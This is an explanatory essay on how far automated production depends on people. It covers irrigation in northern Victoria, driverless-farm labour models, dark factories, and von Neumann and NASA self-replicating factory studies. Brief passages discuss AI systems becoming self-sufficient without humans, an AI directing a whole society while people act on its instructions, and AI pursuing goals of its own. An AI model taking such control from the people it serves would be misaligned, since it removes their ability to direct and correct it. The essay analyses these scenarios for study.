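# Dependence on Automated Production: Who Directs Machines That Maintain Themselves, and What Role People Keep

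## What does it mean for production to run itself, and for people to depend on it?

Automated production means making goods or services with machines that do the physical work and make most of the routine decisions. It developed in small steps. The nineteenth-century economist John Stuart Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy*, described how people first pounded corn between two stones, then turned the upper stone with a handle, and later used wind or falling water to turn it. Tractors, assembly lines and remotely operated water gates automated more of the work, and AI now does some of the planning and fault-finding. If automation went far enough, machines would plant, harvest, manufacture and repair infrastructure with little human work, and people would live on what the machines produced. Writers disagree about whether such an economy could sustain itself, who would set its aims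 and what people would do in it. Some of that disagreement comes from using words like "autonomous" and "control" in several senses.

Suppose driverless machines sow and harvest the wheat in a farming district. The irrigation gates open and close automatically, and robots clear the silt when a gate jams and replace motors that burn out. The residents eat part of the harvest and sell the rest. They might well say that the district runs itself, but that could mean that nobody operates the gates, that nobody repairs them, that the district would carry on without any supplies from outside, or that the machines choose what to plant.

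### Operating, repairing, surviving, choosing

Part of this district already exists in the Goulburn-Murray Irrigation District in northern Victoria, Australia. Water officers there used to travel along the channels setting levels and flows by hand, according to Utility Magazine's *Making a connection* (2015), and farmers had to order water up to four days ahead. Where remote control replaced the hand-worked gates, the wait fell to 24 hours. In a control scheme of this kind, as the University of Melbourne's *Automated irrigation improves water productivity* explains, sensors along the channel send flow and water level readings by radio, software calculates the flow needed to meet demand, and actuators adjust the channel to match. This is automated operation, in which the system does its normal work with nobody standing at the gate.

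The automated channel network still depends on people for repairs. Each year from 16 May to 14 August, the state-owned operator stops deliveries so that crews can work on it. For the 2026 programme, Goulburn-Murray Water's *Winter Works providing number of benefits* (2026) lists about 60 staff, plus contractors, to clear silt from some 70 kilometres of channel, treat weeds in about 300 kilometres, and mend or replace ageing culverts, syphons and bridges. Untreated weeds would interfere with the automated gates. Drones help to find the worst stretches, but a self-maintaining system would have to detect and repair all its own faults without human labour.

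The imagined district meets that standard, since its robots do the digging and the refitting, but it still buys its motors, batteries and chips from elsewhere. A production system's closure is the share of its parts, materials and energy that it makes for itself. A wheat district with a robot repair crew may have very little closure.

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), an essay in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, sets a far higher bar. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, asks what would happen if every human suddenly died. She calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could then keep making more copies of itself indefinitely, starting with the chips, power plants, factories and robots already in place. It would have to repair its equipment, then replace what wears out, then grow by mining new material and building new power sources. Her definition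 depends on deployment as well as ability, so AI that could run a power plant may fall short if people still do the maintenance and no robots are in place to take over.

Who chooses the goals is a separate question. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), complained that "autonomy" mixes self-sufficiency, the ability to take care of itself, with self-directedness, freedom from outside control. Neither implies the other. Their example is the early Mars rovers, which could do more on their own than NASA let them do. A sizeable team of engineers micromanaged them because a mistake would have cost so much. (Self-sufficiency here means only competence at a job in a given setting, which is far less than the ability to outlive humanity.) The opposite arrangement, in which machines direct but still depend on human labour, is at least conceivable.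 In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee differ by decades on when AI will be fully self-sufficient, but Lee accepts that well before then an AI model could make all the high-level decisions for a society while people with cameras and earpieces did the physical work as instructed.

The term "self-directed" is best reserved for a production system that sets and changes its own goals, because the choice of goals is what matters in an economy. Bradshaw and his co-authors credit a household thermostat with a good deal of self-directedness because nobody interferes with it from hour to hour. But a person chose the temperature, so the thermostat does not direct itself in this sense, and neither does a district whose machines plant exactly what the residents ordered.

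Bradshaw and colleagues warn that a machine is self-sufficient only relative to a situation, and this warning applies to all four properties. A home thermostat would be little use outdoors in Antarctica. Robots that clear silt every winter might be of no use after a flood that carried the gates away, so anyone who claims that a district runs itself ought to specify the weather conditions in which it can do so.

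### Taking away the people, taking away the machines

Automation of a whole sector is a matter of degree, and Cotra offers a way to measure it in another post in Planned Obsolescence. She compares how much output the sector would lose without any of its people and without any of its machines. To state her thresholds exactly, let T be the sector's output with people and machines together, M its output with machines alone, and P its output with people alone. Losing the people would then reduce output by a share 1 − M/T, and losing the machines would reduce it by 1 − P/T.

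The sector reaches adequacy when M rises above zero, so that machines alone produce something, however inefficiently. It reaches parity when M exceeds P, so that losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people. It reaches supremacy when M exceeds T, so that removing the people would raise output. Cotra's example of supremacy is chess, where a human partner adds cost without improving a strong program's play. Parity cannot come before adequacy, since M cannot exceed P without exceeding zero.

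Farming has not even reached adequacy. Cotra writes that if nobody could do any of the work that people now do in agriculture, the ploughs and combine harvesters would sit idle and output would fall by 100%. This is true no matter how productive the tractors are. She also guesses that yields would fall by well over 90% if farmers gave up their machines and worked like medieval peasants.

The two losses add up to more than 190% because they measure separate things, how much output would fall without people and how much would fall without machines, and so need not divide a single total. Mill made this point about whether nature or labour contributes more to a product. He thought the question was meaningless when both are indispensable, like asking which half of a pair of scissors does most of the cutting, or whether five or six contributes more to thirty. Because thirty is five times six, nothing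 remains if either factor is lost, so each loss is 100% and together they make 200%. If the contributions were added instead, five and six would make eleven, and the losses would be about 45% and 55%. In general, if machines alone would produce M, people alone P, and both together T, the two losses sum to 2 − (M + P)/T, which equals 100% only when M + P = T.

The two losses can also add up to well below 100%. If robots alone could bring in 90% of a harvest, and villagers alone could do the same, losing either would reduce the harvest by 10%. Because each workforce could largely replace the other, that district is much safer than one where losing either would wipe out nearly the whole harvest, even though both districts might harvest the same amount of wheat on an ordinary day.

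The test removes people from one sector and leaves them at work in the others, so farming could pass adequacy even if people still made every motor used in the fields. The result also depends on how long one waits. If the Goulburn-Murray repair crews vanished tomorrow, the gates would presumably go on filling orders for some time. Water delivery might look adequate after a week, but it would not after several seasons of silt and weed. People might also not notice when the threshold is crossed. Cotra remarks that nobody would bother to hand over AI research as soon as machines could barely manage it, and the same is likely to be true of a farm.

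### Control of the machine and control of the harvest

These thresholds measure output, not whether the people who remain can get what they want, which is roughly what *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) means by control. The paper defines being in control as being able to set goals that are plausibly attainable and would not come about anyway, and then to achieve them reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of states any of which would be acceptable. By this definition, an honest gambler does not control whether he wins the lottery, because he cannot win reliably, and nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does.

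An "entity" is whoever sets the goals, which may be a person, a company or a country, and its "system" is whatever it uses to reach them. A delivery company's system includes its trucks and drivers, though each driver is also an entity with his own goals. According to Chin and colleagues, an entity in control must be able to set goals and reset them when they fail or stop being worth having. Its system must also have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to deal with disturbances ("requisite variety" in cybernetics). The goals of the system's parts must also not conflict with those of the whole.

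This makes it possible to separate direction from oversight. Oversight means observing a system, judging its conduct against its goals and being able to correct it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes it as supervision by at least one person who typically has the authority to influence what the system does or brings about. Oversight can happen on very different timescales. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a radiologist exercises oversight by correcting an AI-written report on one patient, and a designer does so by watching for drift over many cases and eventually retraining the system. Both are overseeing the system rather than directing the hospital, because neither decides what the hospital is for.

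In the Goulburn-Murray district, farmers set the goals by ordering water, and staff called water planners arrange the deliveries with software and automated gates, according to Inside Water's *Irrigation controlled from satellites in remote Australia*. People there both direct and oversee the system, though different people do each. In the imagined district, people could have either role without the other. A resident on the night shift might be able to halt any gate but have no say in whether the water goes to wheat or cotton, or a council might vote for vegetables but be unable to find out whether the machines had planted them.

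Controlling a machine also differs from controlling what one needs from it. Chin and colleagues observe that most writing on "loss of control" concerns failures to constrain an AI system, and much less concerns people losing control of the things they care about, such as a reliable food supply. They give the example of a farmer who cannot cook and so stays hungry after a great harvest. Similarly, residents who can switch off their irrigation machines control those machines, but if doing so means going without food, the switch gives them no control over their food supply. People could also lose that control without any machine seizing power, for example if a fault wrecked the irrigation gates.

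Conversely, under this fairly generous definition, people might command none of the machinery and still control their food, provided they could ask for what they wanted and reliably get it. This holds only while the machines keep responding to new requests. If they delivered the same ration whatever anyone asked for, food would be like the sunrise, dependable but outside everyone's control. That lack of control would matter more for food, because the machines, unlike the sun, need spare parts and have owners.

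### Depending on a machine, an owner or a supplier

People depend on a system when losing it would cause serious harm because no workable substitute is ready. Heavy use alone does not amount to dependence. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes what a person can do, how far that person has come to rely on AI, and how much work the person hands over. A farmer who lets the tractor steer itself every day but could take the wheel tomorrow hands over a lot of work without depending much on the system.

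The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) proposed in *Power-Dependence Relations* that one party's dependence on another rises with how much it wants what the other can provide or withhold, and falls with how easily it can get it elsewhere. A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. People's need for food hardly varies, so their dependence on a supplier is determined almost entirely by their alternatives. Those alternatives depend partly on timing. Goulburn-Murray Water's *Irrigators urged to plan ahead before dewatering campaign starts* (2026) told farmers to prepare for months without access to water. They can manage because they know the dates and it is winter. Losing water for three months over summer, without warning, would be much harder to manage.

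Emerson wrote about relations between people or groups, and a sluice gate is neither. Someone who depends on the gate is exposed to breakdown, but the gate will never raise its price. Bargaining enters with the owner, who can set terms or refuse water altogether, and with the supplier of parts and software, who can put pressure on the owner as well. American farmers owned their John Deere machines and still had to go to authorised dealers for repairs, until the settlement reported in Farm Policy News' *FTC Settlement Secures Right to Repair for Farmers* (2026). (An AI system that pursued goals of its own would blur the line, because the machine itself could then count as one of Emerson's parties.)

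It matters which of these dependences people have, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A second tractor helps if the first breaks down, but not if the maker collapses and both tractors need its servers. Buyers of the electric, self-driving tractors made by the American firm Monarch faced that problem after the company lost its factory and Caterpillar acquired its technology. In The Western Producer's *Monarch electric tractor’s future in Canada unclear as Caterpillar takes over*, the Canadian distributor says it will run its own software on the machines if the Monarch server goes down, which would give its customers a workable substitute.

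Delegation is reversible if people could take the task back in practice, not only in law. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that an organisation can keep both its legal authority over a system and its physical access to it, yet find it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no replacement. Loss of skill is one way this can happen. In the mathematical model of *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a society that has fully delegated a capability to AI cannot recover it through policy alone if the AI then disappears. When the AI in the model was highly capable, keeping a fifth of tasks free of it, equivalent to one day in a five-day week, preserved 92% more capability than the baseline. These results come from equations, and the prediction of slow recovery after the AI is gone has yet to be tested. People do not need to preserve every skill. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves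 Behind* (2026) calls dependence "governable" when people can observe it and keep the abilities their role still requires, such as contesting a decision or recovering from a failure.

The old water officers of northern Victoria show what taking a task back might involve. Lew Humphreys, who became one in 1979, described the job on Goulburn-Murray Water's podcast. Inside Water reports that he collected farmers' order slips and worked out the next day's flows by hand. He learned the job from the officer already on his section, and said nobody could write a manual because the officers all did it differently. Nothing in that history suggests that the law would stop the district from going back to working the gates by hand, but it would need people who knew the sections. The modernisation plans described in Utility Magazine also included removing old channels to free the land for other uses.

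## How much human work does the most automated production still need?

The automated gates of northern Victoria still need repair crews every winter. Other highly automated operations also need human work, sometimes done far from the machines. The most detailed accounts of who does what, and for how long, come from farming, but agricultural economists derived most of those figures from models of typical farms rather than by timing people at work. Accounts of unlit factories are less detailed and mostly repeat the companies' claims.

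### A hectare that nobody entered

In October 2016, engineers at Harper Adams University in England and the company Precision Decisions set out to grow a hectare of cereals with no driver on any machine and no agronomist in the field. They bought ordinary farm vehicles and fitted them with an autopilot designed for drones, on a budget of less than £200,000, according to Harper Adams University's *The Hands Free Hectare project* (2019). Their driverless tractor sowed spring barley in April 2017, and a combine harvester more than 25 years old cut it that September. The crop yielded 4.5 tonnes, below the forecast of 5, according to the UK government news story *Autonomous vehicles for farming*.

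People made the decisions from outside the field. A robot collected soil samples and a drone plucked ears of barley for an agronomist, Kieran Walsh, to inspect. The machines were also slow and needed watching. Farmers Weekly's *Autonomous machine harvests first robot-grown crop* (2017) reported that the combine took around five hours to cut the single hectare, partly because of rain. In Harper Adams University's *Harvest completed at world-first project to farm a crop exclusively with robots*, the team said it had kept the tractor well away from the combine to avoid an accident.

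A second crop, winter wheat, went better, although the team had to abandon its first attempt at sowing because the tractor slipped in heavy rain and could not hold a straight line. The share of ground that the seed drill missed fell from 2.82% to 0.35%, the combine unloaded into a moving trailer for the first time, and the harvest reached 6.5 tonnes.

The trial proved that a cereal crop can go from seed to trailer without anyone entering the field. It is poor evidence of how much labour this takes, because a team of engineers spent each season building and tending equipment for one hectare, and the university's history records yields and sowing errors but not hours worked. Kit Franklin, an agricultural engineer on the team, expected the tractor driver to become "a fleet manager and agricultural analyst". Whether managing the fleet takes less time than driving depends on how often people have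 to intervene.

### Grain takes minutes per hectare, if the machines behave

Driverless tractors have since moved from trial plots to some commercial farms. CBS News' *Automation in agriculture offers solutions for farmers* found them in use on corn, soybeans and lettuce in October 2024, though many small farmers doubted that automated tools could match the workers they would replace.

Big grain farms need little labour even with human drivers. *The economics of US row crop production with large-scale autonomous machines* (Strine, Fiechter and Lowenberg-DeBoer, 2025) models a 2,610-hectare farm in Indiana with half its land in maize and half in soybeans. With ordinary machines, the farm hires 1,536 hours of labour a year, about 35 minutes per hectare, on top of the owner's own work. In the scenario the economists think most likely in the short term, the two tractors, the sprayer and the combine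 are driverless and run for 18 hours a day at 80% of a human driver's efficiency. Hired labour then falls to 131 hours a year, about three minutes per hectare. In their most favourable scenario, it falls to 67 hours.

Part of the remaining human work is moving machines between fields. The farm has 48 fields, so covering them all takes 47 moves, and in the model every move is manual. No country allows autonomous farm machines on public roads, according to Strine and colleagues. People also step in when a machine has a problem, for example by dismissing an alert on a phone or travelling out to guide it past an obstacle. Without people, each machine would at best finish its field and stop. Farming can therefore fall short of Cotra's adequacy threshold even when it needs only minutes of hired labour per hectare.

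Hired labour also depends on how much work falls in the busiest weeks, as well as on the total workload. When Strine and colleagues gave the farm a second lorry, it could harvest closer to the best dates, but hired labour in the most likely version rose from 131 to 240 hours. The extra work fell in months when the owner was already fully occupied.

If the owner can find workers, the driverless farm earns $63 per hectare less than the ordinary one. At $30 an hour, the 1,405 hours saved are worth about $16 per hectare, while the software subscription, which the manufacturer charges for each operation on each hectare, comes to about $68. The comparison changes if the owner cannot hire anyone, because the owner can farm only 1,084 hectares with ordinary machines and has to leave the rest fallow, but can farm all 2,610 with driverless ones.

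These results assume that a machine needs a person for six minutes of each working hour, the lowest value in Strine and colleagues' simulations, which went as high as 54 minutes. Maritan, Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues (2022), in *Economically optimal farmer supervision of crop robots*, found that if no law required supervision, the most profitable amount would range from 13% to 85% of the time a machine spends in the field. The amount depended on how often the operation needed a person, where the supervisor was and how many robots were working. Farmers who supervise from home have to travel to every stoppage they cannot fix with a phone, so waiting in the field is more profitable if stoppages are frequent enough.

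The two sets of percentages do not measure quite the same thing, because supervision includes watching as well as intervening. Still, the Indiana model's 10% is below the entire range Maritan and colleagues found, and three minutes per hectare is best taken as what a very reliable machine would make possible.

### Sugar beet needs fewer hired hands and more of the family's time

How much work a weeding robot saves depends on what it replaces. The FarmDroid FD20, a solar-powered robot widely used in Europe, sows sugar beet and then hoes between and around the plants. It uses satellite positioning to steer and to distinguish weeds from crop. *An economic, environmental, and social analysis of autonomous mechanical weeding* (Maritan, Spykman and colleagues, 2025) modelled the robot's use on a 36.9-hectare Bavarian farm, once as an organic farm and once as a conventional one.

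Without the robot, the organic farm hoes three times by tractor and hires people to weed by hand twice, which takes 18 person-days per hectare. The robot makes 13 passes and reduces hired weeding to 2.7 person-days. But the family's own work on the beet rises from about 0.8 person-days per hectare to between 3.3 and 3.6, because somebody has to supervise the robot, deal with its stoppages and move it between fields. The robot is also slow, because the safety standard under which its maker first sold it limits it to about one kilometre an hour.

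By these figures, hired weeding across the whole beet crop falls from about 133 working days a year to between 22 and 24, while the family's share rises from about six days to 29. Total work falls by more than half and the farm makes more money, but the family does most of the remaining work, and in the model they also have part-time jobs elsewhere. Maritan and colleagues count this as a loss of work-life balance.

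On the conventional farm, the robot increases total labour instead of reducing it, because it replaces herbicide spraying rather than hand hoeing. The family normally sprays twice and spends less than half a person-day per hectare on the crop. The robot raises that to between 2.2 and 2.5 person-days, roughly five times as much, and cuts herbicide use by 90%.

The robot also protects the organic farm against a shortage of seasonal workers, a benefit that a count of hours doesn't include. If only two of the four workers normally assumed in the model are available, the farm loses up to 70% of its gross return without a robot and nothing with one. The robot makes the farm less dependent on seasonal workers but more dependent on a single €89,000 machine.

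### Why machines harvest wheat and people still pick fruit

A combine harvester can cut a whole field without handling plants individually because the crop ripens more or less together. It then separates the hard, dry seed from the straw. Cutting kills the plants, but they would not have produced another crop. A strawberry picker has to find each ripe berry among the leaves, pass over the unripe ones, detach the fruit without bruising it and leave the plant fit to be picked again a few days later.

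Orchard fruit is sturdier but raises many of the same problems. According to *Mechanization efforts in fruit harvesting*, a 2025 article in Choices, robots had not yet harvested tree fruit commercially, and growers would have to change how they manage their orchards to make it possible. Pruning is also hard to automate. A pruning robot builds a 3D model of the tree, uses horticultural rules to choose the cuts, and makes them with an arm. Changing light, shifting backgrounds and the varied size of trunks and branches interfere with the modelling, according to a companion article in Choices, although deep learning has improved it. A wheat field presents few of these difficulties, and farmers have spent generations making it more uniform.

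Labour figures for fruit robots can leave out harvesting, the hardest job. AZoRobotics' *Autonomous Farming Robots Could Cut Costs and Emissions, Study Finds* (2026) describes a model of a 200-kilogram battery-powered robot that works on strawberries, onions, lettuce and peanuts. The researchers assumed that people would supervise the robot for 15% of its working time. The robot prepares the soil, sows, weeds, irrigates and fertilises, but the calculation stops before the harvest, so the 15% excludes any labour for picking.

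The market is similarly uneven. *Is the crop robotics market maturing?* (Daily, 2026) reports on a survey by the consulting firm The Mixing Bowl that lists 400 crop robotics companies, 36% of them new since 2024. Michael Rose, an investor who contributed to the survey, says navigation technology for tractors and combines in row crops is fully commercial and broadly adopted. A tractor that steers itself may still have someone in the seat, however. For farming as a whole, Rose thinks a mix of automated and manual work may be more likely than full automation.

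### Do the machines displace farm workers?

Researchers at the University of California, Davis, concluded in October 2026 that automation changes how farm work gets done without displacing the workers, because the work still takes human knowledge (Quinton, 2026, *The Assumption About Farm Automation That May Be Wrong*).

This can be true even though the models show steep falls in hired hours. In the Indiana model, driverless machines are decisively better than ordinary ones only on farms where the owner cannot find workers, so there is nobody to displace. If most farms that automate are in that position, surveys of them would show that jobs changed but few were lost.

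The organic beet farm is harder to reconcile with the Davis finding. The robot there pays for itself even when seasonal workers are available, and it removes 85% of the hired weeding. The family's knowledge becomes more valuable, but the hired weeders will lose income unless other farms need them. The claim "does not displace workers" seems too broad for that farm, even if it describes many others well.

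Workers who keep their jobs can also find them harder. *Working like machines* (Siegmann, Ivosevic and Visser, 2021) found that in Dutch horticulture, greenhouse climate control and a move into higher-value products offered the potential for more, and more secure, employment, but that people also worked more intensely and their entitlements to rest were being dismantled.

### Factories with the lights off

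Factories should be easier to automate than fields, since their owners control the light, the floor and the shape of every part. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports a record 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, up 9% in a year, with more than 600,000 newly installed.

The typical factory still employs far more people than robots. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) reports a world average of 152 robots per 10,000 employees, or one robot for every 66 people. Germany has one for every 21. Even South Korea, the most heavily robotised country, has more than nine employees per robot. The ratio doesn't measure how much work each robot does, and it leaves out machine tools and conveyors that may have replaced more labour than robot arms have.

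A "dark" or "lights-out" factory can run with nobody on the floor, so it needs no lighting. People's Daily Online's *「ダークファクトリー」を訪ねて AIが支える中国の24時間連続スマート製造* (2026), a Chinese state media report in Japanese, describes one owned by the toolmaker Shenyang Machine Tool. At ten at night, with hardly anyone in sight, driverless carts carry parts to more than ten large machining centres, and robot arms fix the parts in place. The plant can run around the clock, and the company has converted three of its factories this way.

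Wang Xianchun, who heads one of the plant's workshop sections, says that one person used to look after no more than two machine tools and that loading and unloading were manual. He claims that production efficiency has risen by 50%. If he means output per worker, each part still takes two-thirds as much labour as before. The article gives no headcount and does not mention who repairs the machines. It does mention that an AI system raises the alarm when it detects flames or smoking in key areas, which suggests that people still go there.

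China has far more "smart" factories than dark ones. People's Daily Online reports over 56,000 smart factories at the basic level of the official grading, about 500 at the "excellent" level and 15 at the top. In a more ordinary case of automation, nearly 100 welding robots from the Chinese firm Siasun began operating in spring 2026 on the car welding line at the carmaker Geely's plant in Yiwu.

Humanoid robots attract more attention than welding arms but so far do much less in factories. The International Federation of Robotics said in May 2026 that industrial robots would probably remain the backbone of manufacturing, because factory tasks are repetitive and require millimetre precision at high speed. It considers humanoids better suited to service tasks and does not expect factories to adopt them en masse as universal helpers in the near or medium term. The federation represents the conventional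 robot industry, so it has some reason to be sceptical of a rival design. But investors have also faced delays. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories* (2026) reported that the robot maker Boston Dynamics had shelved a stock listing and that Chinese regulators were slowing a rush of humanoid companies to market.

### Moving people to a control room

Some automation moves people away from the machines without removing them from the work. At an ore-processing plant of Guanbaoshan Mining, part of the steelmaker Ansteel, two ball mills grind rock while robots inspect and clean around them. Staff control the whole process from a centre two kilometres away, according to People's Daily Online. This arrangement saves labour only if each person can look after more equipment than before, and the company's account does not include staff numbers.

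If each machine needs a person's attention for a fraction s of its working time, one person can serve at most 1/s machines. That is ten machines at the 10% in the Indiana model, six or seven at 15%, and one at 85%, the top of the range for crop robots. The same calculation applies to a control room for driverless taxis or mine trucks.

In practice the number has to be lower, because several machines can need help at once. If ten machines each need help 10% of the time, independently of one another, two or more will need it at once about 26% of the time. With five machines the figure is 8%. On a farm, failures are unlikely to be independent, since rain that makes one tractor slip will probably make them all slip. A supervisor who copes easily in dry weather could have a whole fleet stopped in wet weather.

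People also have to spend time on call, even when nothing goes wrong. A machine that works 21 hours a day and needs help for a tenth of that time requires about two hours of human attention a day. Those two hours could fall at any point in the 21, so the operator needs people on call for two or three shifts. The operator of a large fleet can share those people across many machines, but a family with one robot has to be reachable all night for a few interruptions.

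The law can require more human time than the machines need. When Maritan, Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues studied supervision in 2022, the European Union and California required a person to supervise a crop robot for 100% of its working time, even where the most profitable level was 13%. The EU's newer Machinery Regulation allows remote supervision, as Maritan and colleagues note in their study of weeding, so an owner can leave the field even if the robot is no more reliable than before.

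### Finding a fault and mending it

Inspection is much easier to automate than repair. An inspection robot can follow a fixed route along a pipe or power line, send back pictures and readings, and repeat the route if it misses something. A repair robot would have to reach the fault, remove the old part, and bring and fit the right new one, often in a place not designed for a robot arm. Because each breakage is slightly different, it would also need to judge when the repair was complete.

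Present deployments are mostly for inspection. People's Daily Online reports that four-legged robots from the Hangzhou company DEEP Robotics work in electricity supply, firefighting, security patrols and the upkeep of industrial equipment. The robots at Guanbaoshan inspect and clean. Cleaning is physical maintenance, but like inspection, it involves repeating much the same movements over the same ground. The article describes no robot there that could replace a worn part in a mill.

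The irrigation district in Victoria divides the work similarly, with drones helping to inspect the channels and crews doing the repairs. Better inspection may even create more work for the crews in the short run, since it finds faults that nobody would otherwise have noticed until something failed. The current division of work doesn't show whether robots could do the repairs too.

### Where the remaining hours go

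| Operation | What machines do | What people still do | Human time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands Free Hectare, England | Sow, tend and harvest one hectare | Build and run the machines, judge the crop | No hours given | Field trial, Harper Adams University |
| Maize and soybeans, Indiana | All field operations | Move machines, deal with stoppages | 3 hired minutes per hectare (35 without autonomy), plus the owner's time | Model, Strine and colleagues |
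| Organic sugar beet, Bavaria | Sow and hoe | Supervise, haul, weed by hand | About 6 person-days per hectare (19 without the robot) | Model, Maritan and colleagues |
| Conventional sugar beet, Bavaria | Sow, hoe and spot-spray | Supervise and haul | 2.2–2.5 person-days per hectare (under 0.5 without the robot) | Model, Maritan and colleagues |
| Machine-tool plant, Shenyang | Carry, load and machine parts | Not described in detail | No headcount | Company claims, People's Daily Online |
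| Ore plant, Guanbaoshan | Grind ore, inspect, clean | Control the process from 2 km away | No headcount | Company claims, People's Daily Online |
| Irrigation channels, Victoria | Set gates and flows | Clear silt, treat weeds, mend structures | About 60 staff plus contractors, three months a year | Operator's figures |

We might expect machines to do all the routine work, leaving people to handle exceptions, repairs and set-up and to take responsibility. The Indiana farm fits this quite well, since its owner and hired workers move machines into position and free them when they get stuck. Responsibility is harder to measure in hours, but it explains why a European farmer once had to stand beside a robot that was working properly.

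The beet farm fits the pattern of people handling only exceptions and repairs less well, because it still needs 2.7 person-days of ordinary hand weeding per hectare even with the robot. Fruit picking does not fit at all. It is the main task of the harvest, and thousands of people still do it every day because even ordinary picking is difficult to automate. Walsh's inspection of the barley samples is not an exception or a repair either, since a farm needs decisions about the crop even in a good year.

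Repair is probably the most undercounted of the four. The Indiana model's six minutes an hour cover only the extra help a machine needs because it is driverless, not the ordinary repairs that any tractor requires. The farm's accounts also leave out the engineers who maintain the driving software, although the farmer helps pay their wages through the subscription. Some of the labour saved in the field has moved to the manufacturer, and no figure for minutes per hectare includes it.

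## Could machines keep the whole system going without people?

A driverless tractor also depends on the factory workers who build it and the miners who dig up the metal. Machines that kept the whole system going would have to do all of that work and build the machines that do it. Somebody would also have to pay to replace what wears out by setting aside part of each year's output. Engineers have worked on the physical problem since the middle of the twentieth century, but solving it would not solve the financial one, or vice versa.

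### Machines that build machines

After helping to design early electronic computers, the mathematician John von Neumann set out to show how a machine could build a copy of itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes his first version, which he worked out only informally. The machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts and follows instructions on a memory tape. It picks up a part, checks whether the tape calls for it, throws it back if not, and joins each correct part to the others. After finishing a second body, it copies its tape into that body and switches it on.

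Von Neumann's machine uses the tape twice, first as instructions for building the body and then as something to copy. Because it can copy the tape without interpreting it, the tape never has to describe itself. This answers an old objection, that a machine containing its own description would seem to need a description of that description, and so on without end.

To make his argument rigorous, von Neumann moved it to an imaginary checkerboard. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its four neighbours. He proved that a pattern on this board could carry out any computation and construct any pattern possible with the available parts. It could therefore construct itself, so there is no logical barrier to self-reproduction.

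The mechanical version, however, is given its parts, and good enough parts make self-reproduction trivial. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that "reproduces" just by inserting a fuse into another robot, which a real factory would first have to make or obtain.

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group at the University of Santa Clara tried to design a factory that would start from raw rock (Freitas and Zachary, 1981). It would stand on the Moon, where construction crews would be expensive and in danger. Rockets would land a 100-ton "seed" whose robots would melt the soil into paving slabs, strip-mine the surroundings and put up a roof of solar cells. A chemical plant would extract useful elements from the soil, a second section would turn them into parts, and a third would assemble the parts into machines.

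The seed would make 100 tons of its own components in a working year, enough for one copy. If each seed built its copies alone, there would be 512 seeds' worth of machinery after ten working years, including one for setting up. If all the machines worked together on each new copy, their number would grow about 2.7-fold a year instead of doubling, because each copy could start work sooner, and output would pass a million tons a year after ten working years. Freitas and Zachary call the figures for the components "only crude estimates" and the design a proof of principle.

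Nobody built the lunar factory, but Freitas and Zachary report that the Japanese firm Fujitsu Fanuc planned to open a plant in November 1980 where robots would help make robots, with 100 supervisory staff. Robots on an assembly line are not reproducing themselves, though, unless machines also make the chips, motors and steel that the factory uses.

### Why the last few per cent are hardest

Freitas and Zachary count information towards a system's closure, along with parts, materials and energy. By this definition, a lunar factory that made every bolt but took its instructions from operators on Earth would still lack closure. It would also need to make enough of each part, fast enough. A factory that makes only half as many bearings as it wears out will eventually stop.

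A design passes the test for closure if the factory can make every part of every machine in it. *Are self replicating machines feasible* adds that the factory must also make all the tools that make those parts. If the factory can't make something, the designer has to add a machine, which has parts of its own. Freitas and Zachary note that the list of parts never ends if each part requires, on average, at least one new part to produce it, but converges if the average is below one. A list that begins with 100 kinds of part grows to 200 if each kind requires an average of 0.5 new kinds, and to 1,000 if each requires 0.9. A modest increase in the complexity of the parts can therefore require a far larger factory.

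Early studies of space manufacturing estimated that factories making products other than copies of themselves could reach 90–96% closure. Engineers called the remainder "vitamin parts", because the factory needed them in small amounts and could not make them. They included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which weigh little but take a great deal of industry to produce. For chips alone, Cotra lists mining high-purity quartz, turning it into silicon wafers and etching the wafers with lithography machines, which the system would also have to build.

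Chemicals pose a different problem. The NASA group calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of new factory. For a design using 18 elements, complete closure took 45 kilograms of soil. For one using the 84 elements in American industry, it took nearly 3,000, because some of those elements are extremely scarce on the Moon. Yet every design the group tested passed 90% closure with between 2 and 14 kilograms, so most of the soil was needed for the last 10%.

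Some equipment also has a minimum size. The lunar design used acid to separate the elements, and Freitas and Zachary put the smallest practical acid plant at about a ton. A small system may need a whole plant to make a few grams of something.

Even at 96% closure, a factory can replicate only as fast as somebody else can expand the supply of the chips and bearings it imports, and it stops replicating if that supply stops. If each 100-ton copy needs four tons of imported parts, going from 256 copies to 512 in one year takes 1,024 tons of imports, and doubling again the next year takes 2,048.

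Later designers tried to work around this in stages. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) proposed landing only 12 tons of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years. People would operate it remotely at first, and it would make a growing share of its own parts until it reached full closure and autonomy. *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (2024) starts instead from a list of materials available on the Moon and designs a machine around them, using 3D printing for the major components.

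The world economy already achieves closure by making all its own machines, as Freitas and Zachary point out, but it relies on people to do so. They add that nobody knows the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy. Machines on Earth would start with the existing mines, power stations and chip plants, so they would not have to fit an industrial civilisation into 100 tons, but they would have to do the work of the people who run these facilities. Even the NASA group thought that a fully automatic lunar factory might be inefficient without a few people on site to handle unforeseen problems. Freitas and Gilbreath describe humans as the most compact and efficient general-purpose self-replicating systems known.

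### How much of its time can a fleet spend on repairs?

A machine economy with every necessary skill could still fail if its machines broke down too often. Suppose robots do all the repairs. If a robot fails once every F hours of work, and each repair takes h hours of robot work, the fleet spends a share h/F of its working time on repairs.

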